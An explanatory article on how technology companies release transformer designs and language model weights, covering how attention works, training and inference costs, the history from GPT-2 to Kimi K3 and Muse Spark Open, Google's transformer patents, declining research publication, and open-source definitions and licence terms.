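# Open Release of Transformer Architectures and Large Language Models by Technology Companies: Effects on Access and Competition

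## Transformers, weights and the ways of sharing them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and programmers build them into other software. A leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power to make, yet large technology companies have given away much of what goes into one. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Since then Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have let anyone download trained models, while the companies with the strongest models have mostly kept them on their own machines. People disagree about whether these releases have spread AI to more users and firms or made more of them dependent on a few suppliers. The effect depends largely on what a company releases.

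### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "river" is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

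Training uses the same task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, an early model, as trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. After billions of these adjustments, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact and style.

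Prediction is hard because the same token can mean different things. In the sentence "The river bank flooded", the token "bank" on its own could refer to a lender or to the side of a river. A transformer settles such questions with an operation called attention, which updates the numbers standing for one token with information from other tokens. The model first computes three short lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of each token, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length. That gives one score per token. It then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With invented scores, the sum looks like this:

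| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |

The model mixes the three value lists in these proportions and adds the mixture to the numbers for "bank", which now strongly reflect "river". The fourth word, "flooded", has no row because a model that predicts the next token can use only the current token and those before it. A real transformer runs many such operations in parallel, each with its own queries and keys, and repeats the procedure through dozens of layers. The numbers that produce the queries, keys and values are weights set by training, so no programmer writes a rule linking "bank" to "river".

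### Four things a company can share

The architecture is the model's design, including how many layers it has, how long its lists of numbers are, and which computations happen in what order. A paper can describe it completely, but a model with random weights produces gibberish, so generating useful text also requires the trained weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Training code feeds text to the model and adjusts the weights. For a large model, it runs across thousands of chips at once. The training data is the text, along with any images and other material.

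A company can publish any of these and keep the rest private. When Moonshot AI opened up Kimi K3 in July 2026, its statement listed the weights, a technical report on the design and training methods, and three pieces of supporting software, including a library for communication between chips. The statement, which the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn carried as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), did not list the training data. Outsiders can therefore run, study and alter K3, but cannot recreate it from scratch.

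An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with material such as code and adequate information about the training data. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the fully open OLMo models, classes Meta's, Alibaba's, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models as open-weight in the lecture *Open Language Models*. A closed model is available only through its owner's products or through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

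### The costs of training, fine-tuning and inference

Training a large model from scratch is by far the most expensive step. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study from Italy's central bank, cites estimates that computing alone cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the base model behind its R1 at only $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, and analysts later doubted it. These models all date from 2023 to early 2025. For a large model of that generation, $100 million is a fair order of magnitude, and the biggest training runs of 2026 have probably cost more.

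Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, for instance on a hospital's records or in a new style of answering. It starts from weights that already work, so it needs far less data and computing than training from scratch. Renting eight AI chips for three hours at $3 an hour each costs $72, which is enough to adapt a small model of several billion weights to tens of thousands of examples. More ambitious further training costs more. Taboga gives about $294,000 for the stage in which DeepSeek taught its base model to reason through problems, roughly a twentieth of the reported cost of the base model.

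Inference means running a finished model to get answers, and its cost grows with use. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3's successor. At those prices, which include any margin the seller takes, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs the customer a little over one cent. Many recent models also generate long intermediate reasoning, which the customer pays for too. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens in one standard set of tests, and Taboga puts the cost of that run at $2,437.

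Someone who downloads a model pays no fee per token but has to supply the hardware. All the weights normally have to fit in fast memory, even if the model uses only a small part of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active for each token, that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. This is near the minimum hardware for a model of this class. A small firm or a keen hobbyist could afford it, but serving thousands of customers at once takes a data centre.

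### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's weights are stored in one or more files, which can be copied like any others. According to *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site TechNews, Kimi K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes and can be downloaded for free from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That is about half a byte per weight. The download takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and the files fit on a single ordinary hard drive. The copy performs exactly as well as the original, so almost all of the cost of a model is in making the first one.

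The copy also works without any contact with the company that made it. If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, everyone who already had the files could still run, alter and share them. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it, but the company cannot turn the model off and usually cannot find out who is running it. When a company offers a model only through an API, every request passes through its computers, so it can log or refuse requests, raise the price or retire the model. It can still release the weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once others have copies, and can then only keep the next version closed.

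### Four early releases

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and Meta tried four ways of releasing language models. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs at a time, and OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for purposes such as fake news and spam. It published a much smaller version instead. Researchers argued about the decision in public. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, called for the full model's release. Another essay, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how the work they released might be misused.

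In May OpenAI settled on what it called a staged release, in which it would publish increasingly large versions of GPT-2 while selected research institutions studied the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. Others followed OpenAI's lead for a time. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and the university and institute researchers behind GROVER, a similar model, held back their own large versions. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019 (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). It published the weights and code to help others detect text written with GPT-2 and to complete a test case for later developers. It acknowledged that larger language models had appeared since August, so a longer delay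 would have done little to limit access to such models.

OpenAI took a different course with GPT-3, describing the model in a paper in May 2020 but not publishing its weights. The model had 175 billion of them, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From June 2020 OpenAI offered access through an API, at first only to applicants on a waiting list. Outside developers could send text and get text back, but could not inspect the model or run it on their own computers. OpenAI argued that the income would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. In September Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, took an exclusive licence to the underlying model. Researchers elsewhere who wanted to inspect a model of that size had to wait until someone else built one. Lambert lists two such efforts in 2022: Meta's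 OPT, which came with the logbook of its training run, and BLOOM, which was built by a large research collaboration.

Meta tried a middle way with LLaMA in February 2023. The models ranged from 7 to 65 billion weights, and Meta sent them only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone put the files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta got some websites to remove copies but could not remove those on private computers. The restriction had depended on every recipient keeping to the terms, and after the leak anyone willing to ignore the licence could get the models.

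In July 2023 Meta loosened its restrictions on access and offered Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion weights, to anyone who accepted its licence. The model was free, even for commercial use, with an exception for companies whose services already had more than 700 million monthly users. A start-up could now lawfully build a product on a large company's model without sending its customers' data to that company.

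### Releases since Llama 2

Most well-known open-weight models since then have followed the pattern of Llama 2, with licences that range from very permissive to fairly restrictive. The dates of the earlier releases below come from Lambert's lecture and Taboga.

- **September 2023:** Mistral AI, a French company, releases Mistral 7B, a model small enough for a good personal computer.
- **July 2024:** Meta releases Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights.
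- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It performs about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- **April 2026:** Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model, a break with its practice since Llama 2 that Fortune (2026) remarked on at the time.
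- **27 July 2026:** Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3, which it had offered through its API since 16 July. In its announcement, the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company conceded that the model still trailed the strongest closed ones.
- **15 October 2026:** Meta returns to large open-weight models with Muse Spark Open.
- **4 November 2026:** Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, again some days after the API version.
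- **1 December 2026:** Amazon (2026) releases Ergo, which ranks ahead of Muse Spark Open on all seven coding tests that the company reports.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, date the Chinese lead over American open-weight models to December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that it was about three months behind the best closed models. The comparison covered only publicly available models, and Raschka noted that the closed laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private.

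## Publishing an architecture: what Google's transformer paper gave away

Google shared the transformer's design when it published it in 2017. Anyone can use the design while Google keeps using it, but they still have to write software, gather data and pay for a training run before they have a working model. Someone who downloads trained weights skips those steps and can have a working model the same day, but learns little from the files about how to train a better one.

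### What the paper and its code disclosed

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) was about translation. Most of the best translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary from each word to the next. Each step has to wait for the previous one to finish, so a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once sits partly idle. The paper replaced recurrence with attention, which lets a model process all the words of a training sentence at the same time. But attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

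The paper contains nearly everything an engineer needs to rebuild the model. It gives the number of layers (six to read the source sentence and six to write the translation), the length of each vector, the formula for every operation and the schedule for adjusting the weights during training, and it links to the code. The training data came from a standard public collection of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones.

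Vaswani and colleagues measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches the wording of human ones. They compared their models with earlier systems, including ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models:

| System | English–German | English–French | Computation for French (billion billion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1,100 |
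| Facebook's convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The lead of two points in German was large for the field. The French result is less clear, because Vaswani and colleagues reported 41.0 in the conference version, slightly below both ensembles. The large transformer needed about a fiftieth of the computation of the Facebook ensemble. It trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, a total of 672 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $2,000, so a university department could afford to check the result.

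### What a reader still lacked

The paper gave readers nearly everything they needed to build a translation system, but little more than the design for something like ChatGPT. The large transformer of 2017 had 213 million weights, and GPT-3 had about 800 times as many. Training a model the size of GPT-3 took a vast collection of cleaned text, many chips, and engineers who could keep those chips working together for weeks. The paper also did not show that a transformer trained on enough raw text would answer questions or write computer programs. It reported results only for translation and for working out the grammatical structure of sentences.

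Some of what the team learned also went unpublished. A footnote credits one author, Niki Parmar, with testing "countless model variants", but the paper reports about twenty. Readers therefore learned which settings worked but few of those that failed, and would have to repeat some of that trial and error when changing the design.

### GPT, BERT and what weights add

Outsiders took up the design quickly. By April 2018 researchers at Harvard had published *The Annotated Transformer*, an online guide to the paper. In June OpenAI presented GPT, the forerunner of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained a transformer to predict the next word in 800 million words of books, then fine-tuned it for particular tasks.

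Four months later, Google borrowed from OpenAI. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) adopted OpenAI's two stages but changed the first. They hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides, whereas GPT could use only the words to the left. This method is better suited to models that classify or search text than to models that write it. To make the comparison fair, they made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT, with 110 million weights. On GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, GPT averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6, and a larger BERT with 340 million weights 82.1. BERT had also trained on about four times as much text as GPT, but Devlin and colleagues concluded from further experiments that most of the gain came from the new training method.

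Google published BERT's weights along with its code, so others could skip most of the computing. According to the BERT paper, training the larger model took four days on 16 of Google's Cloud TPUs, machines built around its own AI chips, for a total of 1,536 machine-hours. Starting from the finished weights, anyone could reproduce each result in the paper in at most one hour on a single Cloud TPU, less than 0.1% of the original training time in machine-hours.

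Pretrained weights also make up for a shortage of data. One GLUE task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has only 2,500 training examples, and a transformer with random weights could learn very little from so few. The larger BERT, already trained on books and Wikipedia, scored 70.1% after fine-tuning, against 56.0% for GPT. Google's 2017 paper had made it possible for a well-equipped laboratory to train a transformer, but with BERT's weights a student who had a few thousand labelled sentences could build a strong classifier in an afternoon.

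### Google's patent

Google had meanwhile sought to patent the design. It filed its first application on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper came out, and the US patent office has granted at least two patents that descend from it. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), granted in July 2020, claims a system that, like nearly every current language model, derives a query from the current position in a text, derives keys and values from the positions up to that point, and uses them to update the numbers for that position.

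The scope of Google's patent is debatable. The 2017 transformer had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. GPT-2 and its successors have only a decoder. According to an answer on the forum LessWrong, *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, the patent covers only models with both parts. That is doubtful because the first claim of the 2020 patent requires a decoder that receives a representation of each input but doesn't mention an encoder. Google also applied for a patent on the decoder-only version, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020).

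Google is not publicly known to have sued anyone over these patents. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla remarked that nobody pays Google for the technology, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a private licence or a threatening letter might leave no public trace. Google does go to court over other inventions, and it lost an appeal against the speaker maker Sonos in October 2026 (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment of Non-Infringement for Sonos*).

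One likely reason for Google's restraint is that its rivals also hold patents and could sue back. Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024) describes defensive patenting, or collecting patents mainly to deter such suits, as a well-established strategy and notes that OpenAI has pledged to use its own patents only defensively. Google's *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation* cites the company's narrower pledge not to sue users or developers of open-source software over specified patents unless they attack first, which would not help a company selling a closed model.

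Developers who use Google's code have firmer protection. Google released the code for the transformer and BERT under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes permission to use any Google patents the code would infringe. Most large developers have written their own versions from the paper, so they get no such permission. They depend on Google continuing not to enforce its patents, which expire around 2038. Google also cannot protect them from other companies' patents. In November 2026, a Texas company with patents on attention sued Anthropic for infringement, as Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports.

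### Whether Google gave away its lead

Economists call a firm's ability to keep the gains from its own invention appropriability. A firm can protect those gains with patents, secrecy, or a head start in reaching customers. Google gave up secrecy by publishing and has not used its patents, so it had to rely on its head start. The Techzine headline *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* expresses a common verdict on the result.

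The timing supports part of that verdict. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, built on Google's design, in November 2022, and Google answered with its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Yet Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who worked on LaMDA, left in frustration because Google was slow to turn it into a product. *AI superstars that Google lost* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) adds that Google took a long time to use the transformer even in its translation service. Publishing the paper let OpenAI compete, but it does not explain why Google kept a working chatbot to itself for over a year.

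All eight authors had left Google by 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started Adept and then Essential AI. Jakob Uszkoreit went into RNA medicines with Inceptive, and Illia Polosukhin went into blockchain software with NEAR. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.ai, and in 2024 Google brought him back in a deal that also licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. In June 2026 he left Google again to join OpenAI. Kahn reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 5% of its share value after Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left. The transformer had been public for nine years by then, so investors must have been worried about something Shazeer could take with him that the paper had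 not already given away.

Publication may have made these people easier to poach, since investors could see whose work mattered. But publishing had also helped Google hire researchers. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for about a decade technology companies attracted academics with good pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. A company that kept its best results secret would have struggled to recruit many of the researchers who produced them.

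Google also got useful work back from outsiders. BERT built directly on OpenAI's GPT, and in 2019 Google began using BERT to interpret queries in its search engine, its most profitable product. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used attention in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google could also profit from transformers without being the only company to have them. Kahn argues that if Google can roughly match its rivals' technology, its enormous reach will probably be enough to sustain it. How much such advantages matter bears on the argument that openness concentrates AI capability.

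Google gave up exclusive use of the transformer design, and several rivals exist because it did. Secrecy might not have kept Google ahead, though, since the company had more than five years before ChatGPT to turn its invention into a popular product.

### Would someone else have found it?

The value of what Google gave away also depends on how soon others would have developed the transformer if Google had kept it secret. Much of the groundwork was already public. Researchers in Montreal had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to a recurrent translation network. By May 2017, several groups had used self-attention, which relates the words of one text to each other, for reading comprehension and summarising. That month, one month before the transformer paper, Facebook's researchers published a fast translation system without recurrence, though it relied mainly on convolution, which combines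 neighbouring words. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) calls the next step, relying mainly on attention, "a natural line of investigation".

Seven years later, the transformer may look more obvious than it did at the time. United States law requires that a patented invention not be obvious to a skilled person, and the examiner granted the patent with several of the earlier attention papers on file. One of the nearest forerunners, a 2016 model that used attention without recurrence to compare two sentences, also came from Google, and Uszkoreit co-authored it.

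Some details of the design were probably easy to replace. Vaswani and colleagues tried two ways of marking word order and got nearly identical results. Using one attention operation per layer instead of eight in parallel lowered translation quality by 0.9 BLEU points, so even a cruder version would have competed with the systems of the day. Because so many groups were working on faster translation, publication probably saved the rest of the field one or two years rather than five or ten, though nobody can test this. It also gave the field a version that already worked well.

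### The retreat from publication

In 2020, OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but still published the model's size and structure. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave many test scores but nothing on the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Semafor reported that by February 2024 the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

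The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that Google DeepMind had begun to vet papers more strictly. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and quotes a researcher who could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper now. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Holding back the work on OpenAI's models suggests that fear of imitation was not the only motive.

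A company that wants to keep a design secret also has to stop people from taking it to a competitor. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some senior DeepMind staff on full pay but out of the industry for up to a year after they leave. Designs go out of date in six months to a year, so that is long enough for much of what they know to become stale.

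Companies also disclose less in the official documents that accompany closed models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). At the end of that year, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the AI industry as a whole was withholding key information. In October 2026, Stan wrote in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought a significant say over what outside evaluators of their models may publish.

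The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues studied all 317 AI companies that had been private and worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025, 许 reports. They counted the papers on which a company's own researcher was first or corresponding author, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI alone accounted for nearly 40% of all citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Meta, and its totals span many years, so they cannot show a decline. The findings do fit an explanation from Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, who said in the same article that a drug company can publish a discovery and still rely on its patent, whereas an AI company gains little from disclosure. Google's experience with the transformer is the best-known example.

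### Technical reports as the new channel

Ioannidis and colleagues did not count blog posts or technical reports, where the public now learns much of what it knows about new designs. According to 许, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that peer review can take months or years. Many companies therefore announce a model in a post or report and release code or data alongside it. DeepSeek and Moonshot do this with their open-weight models. They could hardly hide the architecture anyway, because running the weights requires software that performs exactly the right operations in the right order. A report also gives the reasons for the design and describes the training, neither of which can be learned from the weights.

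DeepSeek's May 2024 report on its V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention, a technique that addresses a memory problem. To write each new token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them each time. Each layer of V2 runs 128 attention operations in parallel, and each operation would normally store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. That comes to 128 × 2 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in one layer. With 60 layers and two bytes per number, a document of 100,000 tokens would fill about 390 gigabytes, several times the memory of a high-end AI chip.

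Those keys and values overlap a great deal, so DeepSeek's engineers designed the model to compress them. For each token, the model multiplies the token's current numbers by a table of weights, which reduces them to a list of 512. The software stores only this list and 64 more numbers that record the token's position. When the model needs the keys and values, a second table of weights expands the list again. Training sets both tables, so the model learns which information it can discard. Each layer now stores 576 numbers per token instead of 32,768, and the same document takes up about 7 gigabytes. One chip can then serve many more users at once, which makes each answer cheaper. DeepSeek reported no loss of quality.

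Moonshot used the same technique in Kimi K2 in July 2025, little more than a year later, without having to discover it. The transformer paper had made the same kind of borrowing possible for OpenAI, but this time the knowledge passed between two Chinese competitors. The reports are less complete than the 2017 paper about their training data. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their training text only in general terms, while Vaswani and colleagues used a collection that anyone could download.

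## What counts as open: released parts and licence terms

People often call DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models open, although the companies haven't released the training data. Whether a model counts as open depends on which parts are released and what the licence lets people do with them. A model can do well on one count and badly on the other. DeepSeek lets anyone do almost anything with R1's weights but has kept the training data private. BLOOM was released with published code and documentation of its data, but its licence forbids certain uses.

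### A ladder of access

People want different things from a model, and the more ambitious ones usually need more material:

| Rung | What someone can do | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Get answers from the model | An API, or the weights and software to run them |
| Inspect | Measure what happens inside the model | Weights and architecture, plus the training data to trace where an ability came from |
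| Adapt | Fine-tune, compress or otherwise change the model | Weights, architecture and fine-tuning code |
| Reproduce | Train an equivalent model from scratch | Training code with all its settings, and the data or a very good description of it |

The licence must also permit each activity. Some owners of closed models let customers fine-tune through an API, but customers cannot take the fine-tuned model elsewhere. Reproducing a model also requires many chips, which no release includes.

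Other schemes make finer distinctions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Irene Solaiman's six-step scale, from fully closed to fully open. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide an AI system into eight components, including computing power and human labour, and argue that each can be more or less open. Their approach suits a regulator weighing the risks of each component, while Solaiman's scale is more useful for someone deciding whether a release is good enough for a particular job.

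### The Open Source Initiative's definition

For ordinary software, the meaning of "open source" has been fairly settled since the late 1990s. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, maintains a definition and approves licences that meet it. A program must come with its source code, because programmers change software by editing that text. Language models have no exact counterpart to source code, since people don't improve a model by editing its billions of weights by hand.

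In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. The developer must also provide enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

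The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to share any training data that they can legally pass on. For public web pages and data sets that anyone can buy, they only need to list what they used and where to get it. They must describe data they can't share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a data set with the same structure from its own patients.

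Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing parts, incompatible terms or both. The OSI stressed that these results were not certifications and that it would not review individual models. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* welcomed the definition but argued that a standard ultimately needs a compliance process for individual systems. Without one, a company may be criticised for misusing the label, but nobody formally rules on whether its model complies.

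### The dispute over training data

The definition angered many free-software advocates. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the public could not reproduce a model without its training set. He blamed the OSI's wish for a definition that some existing systems could already meet, and he thought this approach gave too much weight to companies that would profit from the label. In April 2025 a developer of Debian, a free operating system, proposed a stricter rule but later withdrew it. Under the proposal (*General Resolution*, 2025), a model released without its original training data or program would not count as free software, even if its licence was free.

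The OSI replied that laws permitting training on data often forbid sharing it, so a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a small niche and exclude most medical models. A contributor to the OSI's forum similarly doubted, in *Training data access*, that anyone could train a capable language model entirely on freely licensed text.

The OSI's exception is easiest to defend in medicine, because few people want hospitals to publish patient records. For a general language model, it matters mainly for copyrighted text, which a developer may believe it can train on but not redistribute. Kühn is right that the exception could cover a large part of the training data, and that outsiders would then be unable to check whether the data included test questions or whether the model had memorised somebody's book. The forum contributor's doubt is only partly justified. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners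 trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text. It roughly matched the Llama 2 model of the same size, which was then two years old. Open data is therefore enough to train a usable model, though nobody has shown that this works for a leading one.

Kühn was unsure where to draw the line and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. He wanted the OSI to call its text recommendations in the meantime. The dispute makes little difference to the best-known releases from large companies, because Llama, R1 and gpt-oss don't meet even the OSI's more lenient rule.

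### Permissive and custom licences

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, copy, change and sell the material, provided that they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which covers Google's BERT code, is nearly as permissive. It also gives users patent permission and requires anyone who passes on altered files to mark the changes. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes. Neither licence sets limits based on the user's size, the purpose or what people do with the model's answers.

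Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. It required companies with more than 700 million monthly active users to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The count covered all the products of a company and its affiliates, but only for the calendar month before Meta released the version in question. A company with 500 million users at that time could grow to 900 million and keep using the same version.

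Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, even smaller users must follow a use policy and keep an attribution notice in copies they distribute. A developer who trains a new model with Llama and distributes it must also begin its name with "Llama". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta barred users of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from training other models on their output, but has allowed this with attribution from Llama 3.1 onwards.

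Moonshot AI's terms became stricter from one model to the next. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025), for Kimi K2, adds one clause to the standard MIT wording, requiring any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". Even this requirement divided opinion. Stef asked an OSI mailing list about it in *A new kind of badgeware license?* after seeing people argue online that the clause was incompatible with open source.

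Willison (2026) points out that Moonshot dropped the name "modified MIT" for K3 and added a condition for companies that host models. The *Kimi K3 License* applies this condition to any company that sells customers direct access to a language model, typically through an API. If the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. All revenue counts, so a supermarket chain with a small API business would exceed the limit. A company that only builds K3 into a feature of its own app does not count as a host. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

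Meta describes the licence for Muse Spark Open as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert (2026) lists the conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a use policy. Companies above a revenue limit need a separate licence, though the licence permits internal research and applications. The conditions also cover the model's outputs and derivatives. Lambert therefore thinks it is unclear whether developers can safely use Muse's outputs as synthetic data (text generated by one model to train another).

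The limits differ in what they count and over what period:

| Licence | Limit | Period | Whom it binds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | More than 700 million active users | The calendar month before the version's release | A company and its affiliates, all products together | Must ask Meta for a licence |
| Kimi K3, hosting | More than $20 million in revenue | Any 12 consecutive months | A group that sells access to language models, counting all its revenue | Needs an agreement before commercial use |
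| Kimi K3, display | More than 100 million active users or $20 million in revenue | Each month | A commercial product that uses K3 | Must show "Kimi K3" |
| Muse Spark Open | More than $20 million in revenue | Each month, according to Lambert | A company that deploys the model, counting its entire business | Needs a separate licence |

Press accounts differ on the period that Muse Spark Open's limit covers. If Lambert is right, the limit is $240 million a year, twelve times Moonshot's limit for hosts. A start-up that earned $30 million a year by selling API access would then need an agreement to host K3 but not to host Muse Spark Open.

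A company may also choose different terms for different models. Meta released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. DeepSeek restricted the use of V3's weights when it first released them, then published R1 under the MIT licence a month later.

### Enforcement

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) argues that licences may be a relatively weak form of contract, because a company can act against a violation only after it has happened. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that physical access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governments than legal restrictions. In 2024, for instance, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's policy forbade military use.

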